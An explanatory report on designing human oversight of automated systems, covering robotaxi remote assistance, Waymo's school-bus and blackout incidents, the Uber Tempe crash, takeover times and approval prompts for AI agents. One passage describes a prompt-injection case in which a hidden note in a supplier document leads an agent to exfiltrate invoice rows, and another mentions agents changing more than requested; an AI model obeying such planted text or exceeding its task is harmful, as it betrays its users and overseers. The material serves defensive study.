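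Remote workers may have had no part in many of the other school bus incidents. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 for a software update that it had already installed by mid-November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. NHTSA said that most of the incidents came after the update. The NTSB is also investigating a similar event in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

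In *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo told CBS News that the incidents had caused no collisions and that it was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars commit such violations perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and the company refused.

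Whatever the NTSB concludes, the question is flawed because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could mean that it isn't a school bus, or that it is one with its lights off. The question also leaves out the stop arms, and the NTSB describes no option for "I can't tell". A better question would be "Are any red lights flashing or stop arms out?", with the options "yes", "no" and "can't tell". This might not have changed the answer in January, but it would be harder to misunderstand, and a wrong answer would be easier to investigate.

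### Ask less often, and about larger decisions

An organisation can remove most approval prompts by asking only about actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so a person approving only those would get about 8 requests per 1,000 calls. The true share could differ, because a model classified the calls with limited information about the customers' systems. Some reversible actions are also harmful enough to need approval.

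But fewer prompts don't necessarily produce better decisions. Yan compared three designs with 113 people. Those who reviewed every action got 18 prompts and blocked 59.6% of the actions outside the task. In a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and sent the other 10 to the person, including all 7 that were outside the task. This group blocked 53.9% of those actions, and a person had seen every one that got through.

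A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of out-of-bounds actions. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they saw. Later recruits all went into this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. Some approvals were also reasonable, such as when 98 of the 109 people who got the question let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Still, a rule set to "ask" isn't much of a safeguard.

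Asking people to approve a whole plan is more promising than asking them to approve each step. A developer can judge a plan to "rebuild the test database from last night's copy, without touching the live one", but may not be able to judge the twelve commands that carry it out. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had requested, Wu and colleagues found that 59% wanted it to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others.

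Approving a plan shouldn't authorise every command the agent later connects with it. For example, the agent may discover halfway through that last night's backup is incomplete, and delete something to make room for another. The gate must therefore compare later commands with the plan, and a person must still be asked to approve each irreversible step separately, once its exact target is known.

### Put the evidence next to the question

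Many approval prompts give people almost nothing to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and that the most informative displays are those for file edits and whole plans.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps reviewers to have better evidence. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A malicious note hidden in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file and ask to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

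They gave four groups of 20 people different versions of the approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
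| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The last version added no facts, but it put the user's original instruction at the top and showed the exact action. It also stated the combined result in a sentence or two: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the agent would send it to the auditor. Reviewers could open the records behind each claim. They approved fewer unsafe requests with this version than with the log, but with so few people the difference is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse.

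Good evidence takes time to read. At these speeds, 100 questions would take 55 minutes with the best screen and 27 minutes with the one with the least information, which is another reason to ask less often. The summary can also be wrong. In a separate test, the software that traced the data's origins detected 89% of violations, and the reviewer would not see any consequence it missed. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can make people rely on a machine too much, and reduce that reliance only when checking them is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the relevant record is therefore more useful than the agent's confident explanation of why its plan is safe.

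When a coding agent needs approval, a useful prompt might read: "This deletes 4,212 customer records from the live database. The last backup is 17 hours old. You asked for the test data to be cleared." A program should take the record count, the target and the backup time directly from the systems, because the agent may be wrong about any of them.

### Choose a safe default and check the dangerous answer

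An answer of "can't tell" should trigger the same safe default as no answer. The robotaxi in Austin had a good default, since it waited where the law requires vehicles to stop for a loading bus until someone told it otherwise. But a one-word answer from one person was enough to override that default.

If that answer is a mistaken "yes", the car waits until the bus leaves, perhaps a minute later, but a mistaken "no" could kill a child. So a "yes" can take effect at once, while a "no" should need a second check. The car could check its own cameras and stay put if they still show flashing lights, ask another worker, or wait for the bus to move.

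Suppose a worker wrongly answers "no" once in 100 such cases. If two workers' errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. If 10% of the errors have a shared cause, such as a blurred video feed, the formula for common-cause failure gives about one in 900. That is still a ninefold improvement, and it takes only a few seconds of a second person's time. Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared feed, so the second worker should see a different camera's view where possible.

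The second person shouldn't see the first answer, because people can defer to a colleague much as automation bias leads them to defer to a machine. Hiding the machine's guess at first also helps. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely on AI less blindly when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. A remote worker could watch the clip and pick what the bus is doing from a short list. A developer could type the name of the database about to be deleted, which takes a few seconds and is tolerable only because the question is rare.

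## Design for people who must watch and take over

Unlike a remote worker who gets a question from a robotaxi, the safety driver in a test car often gets no prompt to make a decision. Her job tends to get harder as the car's driving improves. The car may drive well for hours, but she has to notice when it doesn't and take direct control within seconds, which engineers call a takeover.

### Bainbridge's argument

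In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account from process plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate what they can because they regard operators as unreliable, then leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching and taking over, and automation weakens the abilities that both require.

Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that a person watching a display on which very little happens loses attention after about half an hour, however motivated they are. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

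The watcher also loses track of the situation. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic controller in an emergency doesn't have that time. The controller may also have been compensating for the fault, so that nothing looked wrong until it could no longer do so.

Operators who rarely run a process by hand also lose the skill to move it smoothly to a new setting with few actions, so they overshoot and have to correct. Takeovers require more skill than usual because they happen when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that their successors would never get that practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment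 in training.

Later experiments support part of this. In pooled results from 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, performance was better with more automation while the machine worked (a rank correlation of +0.51), but worse when it broke down and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). Awareness of the situation also fell with more automation (−0.29), although four of the eleven experiments that measured it found no effect and two found the opposite. These correlations, which can run from −1 to +1, measure how consistently performance and awareness changed with automation, but not by how much.

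Performance after a breakdown dropped far more consistently (−0.90) when the machine went from helping people analyse a situation to choosing the action for them. This is limited support for a design rule, because only two of the six experiments behind it seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and the same research group ran both. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and laboratory sessions are too short to test whether skills fade over months or years.

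Results are less consistent for cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver watches. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on. Some found that workload was less than ideal, while others found it was similar to manual driving. A company can't safely assume that its drivers will stay attentive just because drivers in another car did.

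### From the alert to the brake

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. They measured from the alert, or from the critical event if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. In that time the driver has to get through several steps:

1. **Alert.** The driver notices a signal or a hazard. An alert with sound or vibration cut the average time by about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual one, though few experiments tested this.
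2. **Look.** The driver's eyes return to the road. A visual task such as reading added about 0.3 seconds even with the hands free, and starting with closed eyes added 1.2 seconds.
3. **Understand.** The driver works out what is happening. Other traffic added about half a second.
4. **Decide.** The driver chooses between braking and steering.
5. **Act.** Hands and feet return to the controls. Holding a phone or other device added 1.3 seconds.

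The experiments timed the takeover as a whole, so matching each delay to one step is partly guesswork. A phone, for example, occupies both the eyes and the hands.

The average takeover time across all the studies was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it is a poor measure of how fast they could have reacted. Drivers generally took longer when they had more time, averaging 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with low urgency. Only five of the studies used real cars, and drivers in a simulator know that nobody will get hurt.

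### Why the average is the wrong design figure

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h alerts its driver to a lorry stopped ahead, and an engineer assumes the driver will brake after 2.7 seconds. The car covers 37.5 metres in that time and another 13.8 metres while braking at 7 m/s², so the engineer sets the alert to sound 51 metres from the lorry. The table compares a driver who takes 2.7 seconds with one who takes 5.2. The times for the individual steps are illustrative.

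| Time after alert | Driver who takes 2.7 s | Driver who takes 5.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hears the alert, 51 m from the lorry | Hears the alert, 51 m from the lorry |
| 1.0 s | Looks at the road, 37 m away | Still looks at a phone, 37 m away |
| 2.0 s | Decides to brake, 24 m away | Looks up, 24 m away |
| 2.7 s | Brakes, 14 m away | Puts the phone down, 14 m away |
| 3.7 s | Still braking, about 3 m away | Hits the lorry at 50 km/h |
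| 4.7 s | Stops just short | – |

The second driver isn't especially unusual. Some drivers respond much more slowly than most, a pattern that a log-normal distribution describes fairly well. If drivers average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation (typical spread) of 1.3 seconds, about 5% take longer than 5.2 seconds. With the alert at 51 metres, 59 of every 100 drivers would stop in time, 23 would hit the lorry while braking, and 18 would hit it without braking.

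| Takeover time the design allows | Alert distance | Drivers too late, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s | 51 m | 410 |
| 5.2 s | 86 m | 50 |
| 7.0 s | 111 m | 10 |
| 10 s | 153 m | 1 |

The 1.3-second standard deviation between drivers is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but that is the spread between the averages of different test conditions. They also found that the average and the spread between drivers rise together, so anything that slows the average driver probably slows the slowest ones more. If using a phone adds 1.3 seconds to the average and the spread grows in proportion, the slowest 5% take more than 7.7 seconds, instead of more than 5.2.

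In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides about the same analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions are the outliers. They add that the analysis covered how long drivers took to take over, not how well they did it; a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds may still swerve into the next lane.

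### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

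| Time before impact | Uber's driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | – | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
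| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 s | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 s later |

The system had detected the pedestrian early enough, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might cause needless hard braking. The operator was supposed to step in during that second, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began. Afterwards, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the crash, not just to make it less severe.

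The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine that rarely fails. That seems only partly right, since putting on a show is a choice and Uber's rules forbade phone use. But Uber had good reason to expect operators to use their phones, because its infrequent checks of camera footage had caught 18 of them breaking the rule in less than a year.

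According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start to respond. The lower figure assumes that she noticed the pedestrian only after the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, and had to brake within 1.9 seconds to stop in time. That limit looks slightly too strict, because it appears to subtract the car's full stopping time from the time to impact, and a braking car covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed. The car was 74 metres away and needed about 22 metres to stop, which leaves about 2.6 seconds. An operator with her eyes on the road and her hands near the wheel should usually be able to respond in that time, but it is close to the average takeover time and leaves little margin.

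Uber had removed several safeguards that didn't depend on the operator's attention. The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies were concerned that the radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes couldn't rank two competing commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the factory braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was assessing its own product. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reproduced the conditions on a track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided it or slowed a great deal.

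About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and could have spotted a hazard or noticed a colleague watching television. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

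### What the remedies can achieve

After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. If the Tempe car had had this system with a three-second limit, the chime would have sounded about three seconds before impact. That would have left the operator roughly 1.9 seconds to look up, understand and brake, less time than an average takeover takes. But seven of the operator's glances away in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds, so a supervisor could have learned of the problem well before the pedestrian stepped out. Attention monitoring therefore seems more useful for catching bad habits than for preventing a crash at the last moment. NTSB said only that the change begins to address the oversight problem, and it reported no test of how well the system works. The cameras also can't detect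 whether someone looking at the road is thinking about it.

Warning the driver earlier has better support. Reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds and that ten is probably enough. Drivers with a larger time budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average to respond, which used up some of the extra time. A warning also helps only with problems that the machine detects. Earlier on the Tempe trip, Uber's system warned the operator that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. It could not give a similar warning about the pedestrian, because it didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

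To maintain skills, Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator. Practicing fast reactions requires a realistic simulator, but a crude one can teach how the process generally behaves. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses. Drivers in experiments were a full second faster at their second takeover than at their first, but they had just done one and may have been expecting another, so this is weak evidence for the value of monthly practice. Practice also can't replace attention. Uber's training had included dummies that simulated pedestrians crossing the road.

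The case for shorter shifts rests mainly on vigilance research. Uber cut the maximum driving time per shift from ten hours to four, with a compulsory break after two. If attention fails after half an hour, two hours is still four times as long as an operator can stay attentive, although a city street offers more to look at than a quiet control panel. The limit would have made no difference in Tempe, where the system had been driving for 19 minutes since the operator last switched it on and investigators found no sign of fatigue.

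The strongest remedy is to design the machine so that safety never depends on a fast takeover. Bainbridge wrote that failures which develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process. When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on, allowed its own system to brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable, and put a second person back in the car. It also lowered its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25. An operator who saw a pedestrian at the distance where Uber's system first detected the one in Tempe would have about nine seconds to start braking at 25 mph, compared with about four at the speed of the crash.

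A person can still take over when the situation allows minutes instead of seconds. For example, a car that has already stopped safely can wait while somebody works out how to get it moving, so even the slowest driver delays the trip without putting lives at risk.

### Watching a software agent

*AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, applies her argument to people who monitor AI agents doing office work, and much of it still holds. A developer watching an agent for three hours is also waiting for a rare failure among long stretches of competent work. Bainbridge pointed out that when a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. A developer skimming changes to forty files is in much the same position. A programmer who stops writing code could also lose some of the skill needed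 to repair what an agent has broken.

A developer can usually pause a coding agent, so the useful measure is how long they need to understand a half-finished task, not their reaction time. An agent that runs ten commands a minute will run another 150 while the developer spends a quarter of an hour catching up, so the developer should pause it before starting to read. Pausing can't reverse a deletion that took a tenth of a second. Irreversible commands need an automatic check before they run because a person can't react in time, which is also why cars need automatic emergency braking.

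The half-hour limit comes from people watching displays, and the takeover times come from drivers, mostly in simulators. A company can't use these numbers to determine how long a developer can usefully watch an agent's log, or whether doing some tasks by hand each week maintains the necessary skills. A company that depends on developers to step in could get a first estimate of takeover time by pausing an agent halfway through a real task and timing how long they take to explain what the agent has done and what it was about to do.

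## Staff a remote operations centre

A robotaxi that has stopped safely can wait for help, so one person in an office can serve many cars without having to react within two seconds. But a waiting car takes up road space, and it gets help only when somebody is free. How many staff a centre needs depends on how often cars request help, how long each request takes to answer, and how many requests arrive at the same time.

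### What remote staff do

The simplest job is answering a car's request for help. According to Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, these tasks range from checking whether a car is empty or dirty to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A car may send a request even when it could confidently carry on, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests before anybody answers. Connection delay hardly matters for this work, because half a second of transmission adds less than 2% to an answer that takes 30 seconds. The age of the picture matters more, because a cyclist may have entered the lane since the worker looked.

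Giving the car a path takes more judgement. Motional's letter describes a car that stops at a blocked pick-up area and sends the remote worker a proposed plan. The worker approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage. The worker needs video clear enough to judge gaps and kerbs, but the car can still wait for the video.

Driving remotely is much more sensitive to delay, which counts in both directions. The picture is already old when it arrives, and the command takes time to get back:

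distance travelled before the car responds = speed × (delay there + reaction time + delay back)

If the signal takes a quarter of a second each way and the remote operator takes one second to react, a car at 30 mph travels 20 metres before it responds. At 10 mph it travels 6.7 metres, and at 2 mph it travels 1.3 metres. Tesla's letter says its staff can take direct control only at 2 mph or less, after other options have failed, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a worker move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. Using it is close to remote driving, but Waymo said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

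The remaining job is incident response, which means dealing with collisions, police, passengers and tow trucks. It needs reliable phone lines as well as a data link. Waymo designs its collision alerts to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, but the car pulls over whether or not they confirm the collision. Pulling over was so harmful in the Cruise crash because a person was trapped under the car, and the letter doesn't explain how Waymo's car would rule that out.

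Any of these connections can fail, so the car must also be able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. Interiano (2026) told the senator in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora requires its driverless lorries to stay safe if nobody answers their requests, for example by pulling off the freeway.

### What seven companies told the Senate inquiry

Senator Edward J. Markey's office wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 and published its findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). According to the report, none of the companies would say how often staff intervene. Their other answers varied a good deal.

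| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, and drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not given |
| Waymo | Advise and suggest paths, with the 2 mph tool in reserve | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
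| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Worst case 333 ms |

The inquiry treats the variation in delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. But most of these companies don't drive their vehicles remotely, and the inquiry acknowledges that nobody has established what delay makes remote advice dangerous. The 300-millisecond figure matters most for Tesla, which did not report its delay.

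The inquiry has stronger evidence about the advice remote workers give. Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous suggestions, yet the Waymo car in Austin passed the school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Markey's office also objects that about half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and needn't hold a US driving licence. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules and reserves complex emergencies for a team in the United States. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate when he published the findings, and said he was preparing a bill (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

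The wait before a person picks up the request probably matters more than the network delay. Markey had asked for the length of that wait, including the worst case. Waymo answered that the average time from request to response, including the worker's review, is "a matter of seconds". An average can hide a few very long waits. If 99 requests take five seconds each and one takes ten minutes, the average is about 11 seconds.

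Companies are reasonably wary of publishing a raw count of requests. Waymo's cars send many requests that they then resolve alone, so the count would overstate how much they depend on people. The mix of requests also changes. Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, though this doesn't show that the total fell. A company could avoid most of these problems by publishing how often a person's answer changed what the car did and how many cars waited more than a minute for a reply.

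### How many cars one person can serve

Researchers who study people supervising robots use a quick estimate called fan-out, the number of machines one person can serve:

fan-out = time a machine runs unattended ÷ time an intervention takes + 1

Suppose each car asks for help once an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to answer. The car runs unattended for the other 3,570 seconds, so the fan-out is 3,570 ÷ 30 + 1, or 120 cars per person. The added 1 is the car the person is helping at that moment. A fleet of 2,000 active cars would keep about 17 people busy. These rates are assumptions, since no company publishes its own.

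Waymo reported that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 cars. The company says these people advise and do not drive. The ratio supports that, because even if only half the cars were on the road and nobody took a break, staff could attend to fewer than 5% of them at once. The ratio doesn't show how much the cars depend on the help they get.

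Fan-out gives an average workload, and a centre with only enough people for the average will keep cars waiting. Requests arrive unevenly even on a quiet day, and time that staff spend idle in one minute can't clear a queue in the next. For the same 2,000 cars, the standard formula for a queue with several servers gives these waits, assuming that requests arrive at random and that answer times vary around 30 seconds:

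| Staff at their desks | Average wait before anyone starts on a request |
|---|---|
| 17 | 82 s |
| 20 | 3 s |
| 25 | 0.1 s |

Three extra people remove nearly all of the wait. A manager may want to cut them because staff are idle for a sixth of their shift, but cars would then stand in the road for more than a minute on average.

The centre also has to cover breaks and nights. May Mobility gives its staff a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch, which leaves 6 hours 55 minutes of active work in a shift of 7 hours 45 minutes. On that pattern, a centre needs 23 people on shift to keep 20 at their desks. To keep 20 desks occupied 24 hours a day, seven days a week, it needs 96 employees each doing 35 hours of active work a week, before allowing for holidays and illness. Aurora uses 12-hour shifts, which seems long, although answering occasional requests is probably less tiring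 than watching a road.

### When all the cars ask at once

The random arrivals in that table come from cars that run into trouble independently. A power cut, a flood or a faulty software update causes the same problem in many cars at once, and calculations based on independent requests will not predict the result.

If the 2,000 cars each start sending six requests an hour instead of one, the centre receives 12,000 an hour. A staff of 70, four times the number needed on a normal day, can handle 8,400 an hour if each person answers 120. The backlog at first grows by 60 requests a minute, so the centre is overwhelmed within minutes.

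The backlog eventually stops growing because cars send no new requests while they wait. If each car sends a request ten minutes after its last answer, 70 people can keep only 1,400 cars moving. The queue then settles at about 530 cars, each waiting nearly four minutes.

Delays get worse because an emergency also slows each answer. The worker has to make sense of a junction full of stopped traffic, and the car may be boxed in. If an answer takes 60 seconds instead of 30, the centre can keep only 700 cars moving, while about 1,230 wait for nearly 18 minutes each. The stopped cars then block others, which leads to more requests.

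The company could handle the original 12,000 requests by adding at least 30 people to the 70. Alternatively, it could halve the number of requests, which would keep only 50 people busy. Halving the requests looks far cheaper, especially as the extra 30 people would have little to do for most of the year.

A failed login service could likewise make all of a company's coding agents ask for help at the same time, although, unlike stopped vehicles, they would not block a road while they waited.

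### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it's safe to proceed. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days later, that it had introduced these checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution".

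In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) gave a timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | First signals go dark, and cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
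| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up parking and recalling the cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except in areas still without power |

The filing doesn't explain why the trouble started five hours after the first signals failed. The sun had just set, which may have made the junctions harder to read, but that is a guess.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could handle the junctions. The problem was the queue for confirmation, which left some cars waiting at junctions with their hazard lights on while other traffic steered around them. A resident told Fortune that five cars were crowding the junction outside his flat.

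Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The CPUC defines these as stops in which a car can't proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and somebody had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

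The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three of the stopped cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. The mayor said he called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to clear its cars off the road immediately, which it did.

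In its accounts, Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention a lost mobile connection, which several experts at first suspected the blackout had caused. Koopman, the engineer who has followed Waymo's other incidents, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Waymo suspended it 55 minutes after the surge, which supports his view. In the worked example above, about 330 cars are already waiting after ten minutes.

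In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates about another cause. Companies may have poor systems for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests when there are more than staff can handle, which could make delays build up beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A system that treats each car as independent can't easily clear such a jam, because someone has to free particular cars first.

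### What regulators have established since

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo, citing trade secrets, declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline at a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026. Waymo supplied both in the filing three weeks later, but it left out the number of confirmation requests, the length of the waits, and how many cars stood at dark signals because nobody had answered. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell how short of staff Waymo was.

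City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March. The company apologised and said the surge had also slowed its hotline for first responders. City officials said one of their contacts with Waymo had taken almost an hour. Waymo wouldn't say how long its cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. It also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to operating cars, although it had published its total staff and fleet numbers two weeks earlier.

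SFCTA reported in its account of the hearing that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. It seems to have counted stops as cars, since only 829 robotaxis were in the area. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's filing, as 63 is just under 4% of 1,593 stops.

Later action by regulators has mostly concerned other faults. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. CBS News also mentions traffic disruptions involving Waymo cars during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. It gives no cause for them, so they can't show whether the changes Waymo made after the blackout were enough. But a company can plan its staffing for fireworks because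 it knows the date in advance.

### Plan for the surge

An operator can add staff quickly by keeping some people on call and training office staff to answer the simplest questions. Zoox monitors the workload at its centres in real time and can bring in more staff, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Waymo has four centres and automatically reassigns work if one fails, but this doesn't add staff when all four are busy. Each of Waymo's 70 people can handle only the kinds of request they are certified for. In a disaster, police calls and tow truck requests all go to the US team. Half of the staff work in the US, and only some of them are on that team.

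First responders need a line that doesn't depend on the same busy people. The operator also needs enough field crews. If each of the 63 retrievals took 45 minutes, ten crews would have needed nearly five hours to complete them.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophe, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backup staff would help with a surge in requests for help, but not if an earthquake cut the network. The operator therefore also needs a plan for cars that have to operate without remote help.

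### Answer the right cars first

When requests outnumber staff, answering them in order of arrival wastes effort. Suppose a robotaxi stops at a traffic light that has lost power and four more queue behind it. If one of those four is first in the list, a worker may spend 30 seconds telling it to proceed while the car in front still blocks it. Answering the front car first can free all five.

A sensible order would put cars that block an emergency vehicle first, then cars with a passenger in danger, then those holding up other traffic, and finally those already parked. The software has to track where every car is and which cars are blocking which others, so it has to treat the fleet as one system. It should also drop requests that cars have already resolved and raise the priority of a car whose situation gets worse. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system, but did not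 give enough detail for anyone to judge it.

### Give one answer to many cars

Most of the requests during the blackout were about the same issue, the power outage. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so its cars treat dark signals there as expected and send fewer requests. It has also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. These look like the most useful of its changes because they reduce requests when staff are busiest.

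Because the answer is shared, a wrong label on a district could affect hundreds of cars. The label should therefore state only the general fact and leave each car to assess its own junction, where a police officer may be directing traffic or the power may have returned. A second person should check the label before it takes effect, which is worth a minute if the label replaces thousands of questions. The label should also expire after, say, half an hour unless somebody renews it.

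### Suspend service before the queue forms

In the worked example, the company can park some cars early and lose almost no fares or rides, the losses that may make operators hesitate to suspend service. The 70 staff can keep 1,400 cars moving at six requests an hour, whatever the size of the fleet. If all 2,000 stay on the road, about 530 end up waiting in traffic. Parking those 530 at the kerb first keeps the junctions clear while the same 1,400 carry passengers.

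The operator should set the trigger in advance. It might stop accepting new trips in a district when the average wait for an answer passes one minute, and start parking cars when the wait passes two. Parking cars nearby is better than calling them all back to the depot, because every returning car has to cross more dark signals.

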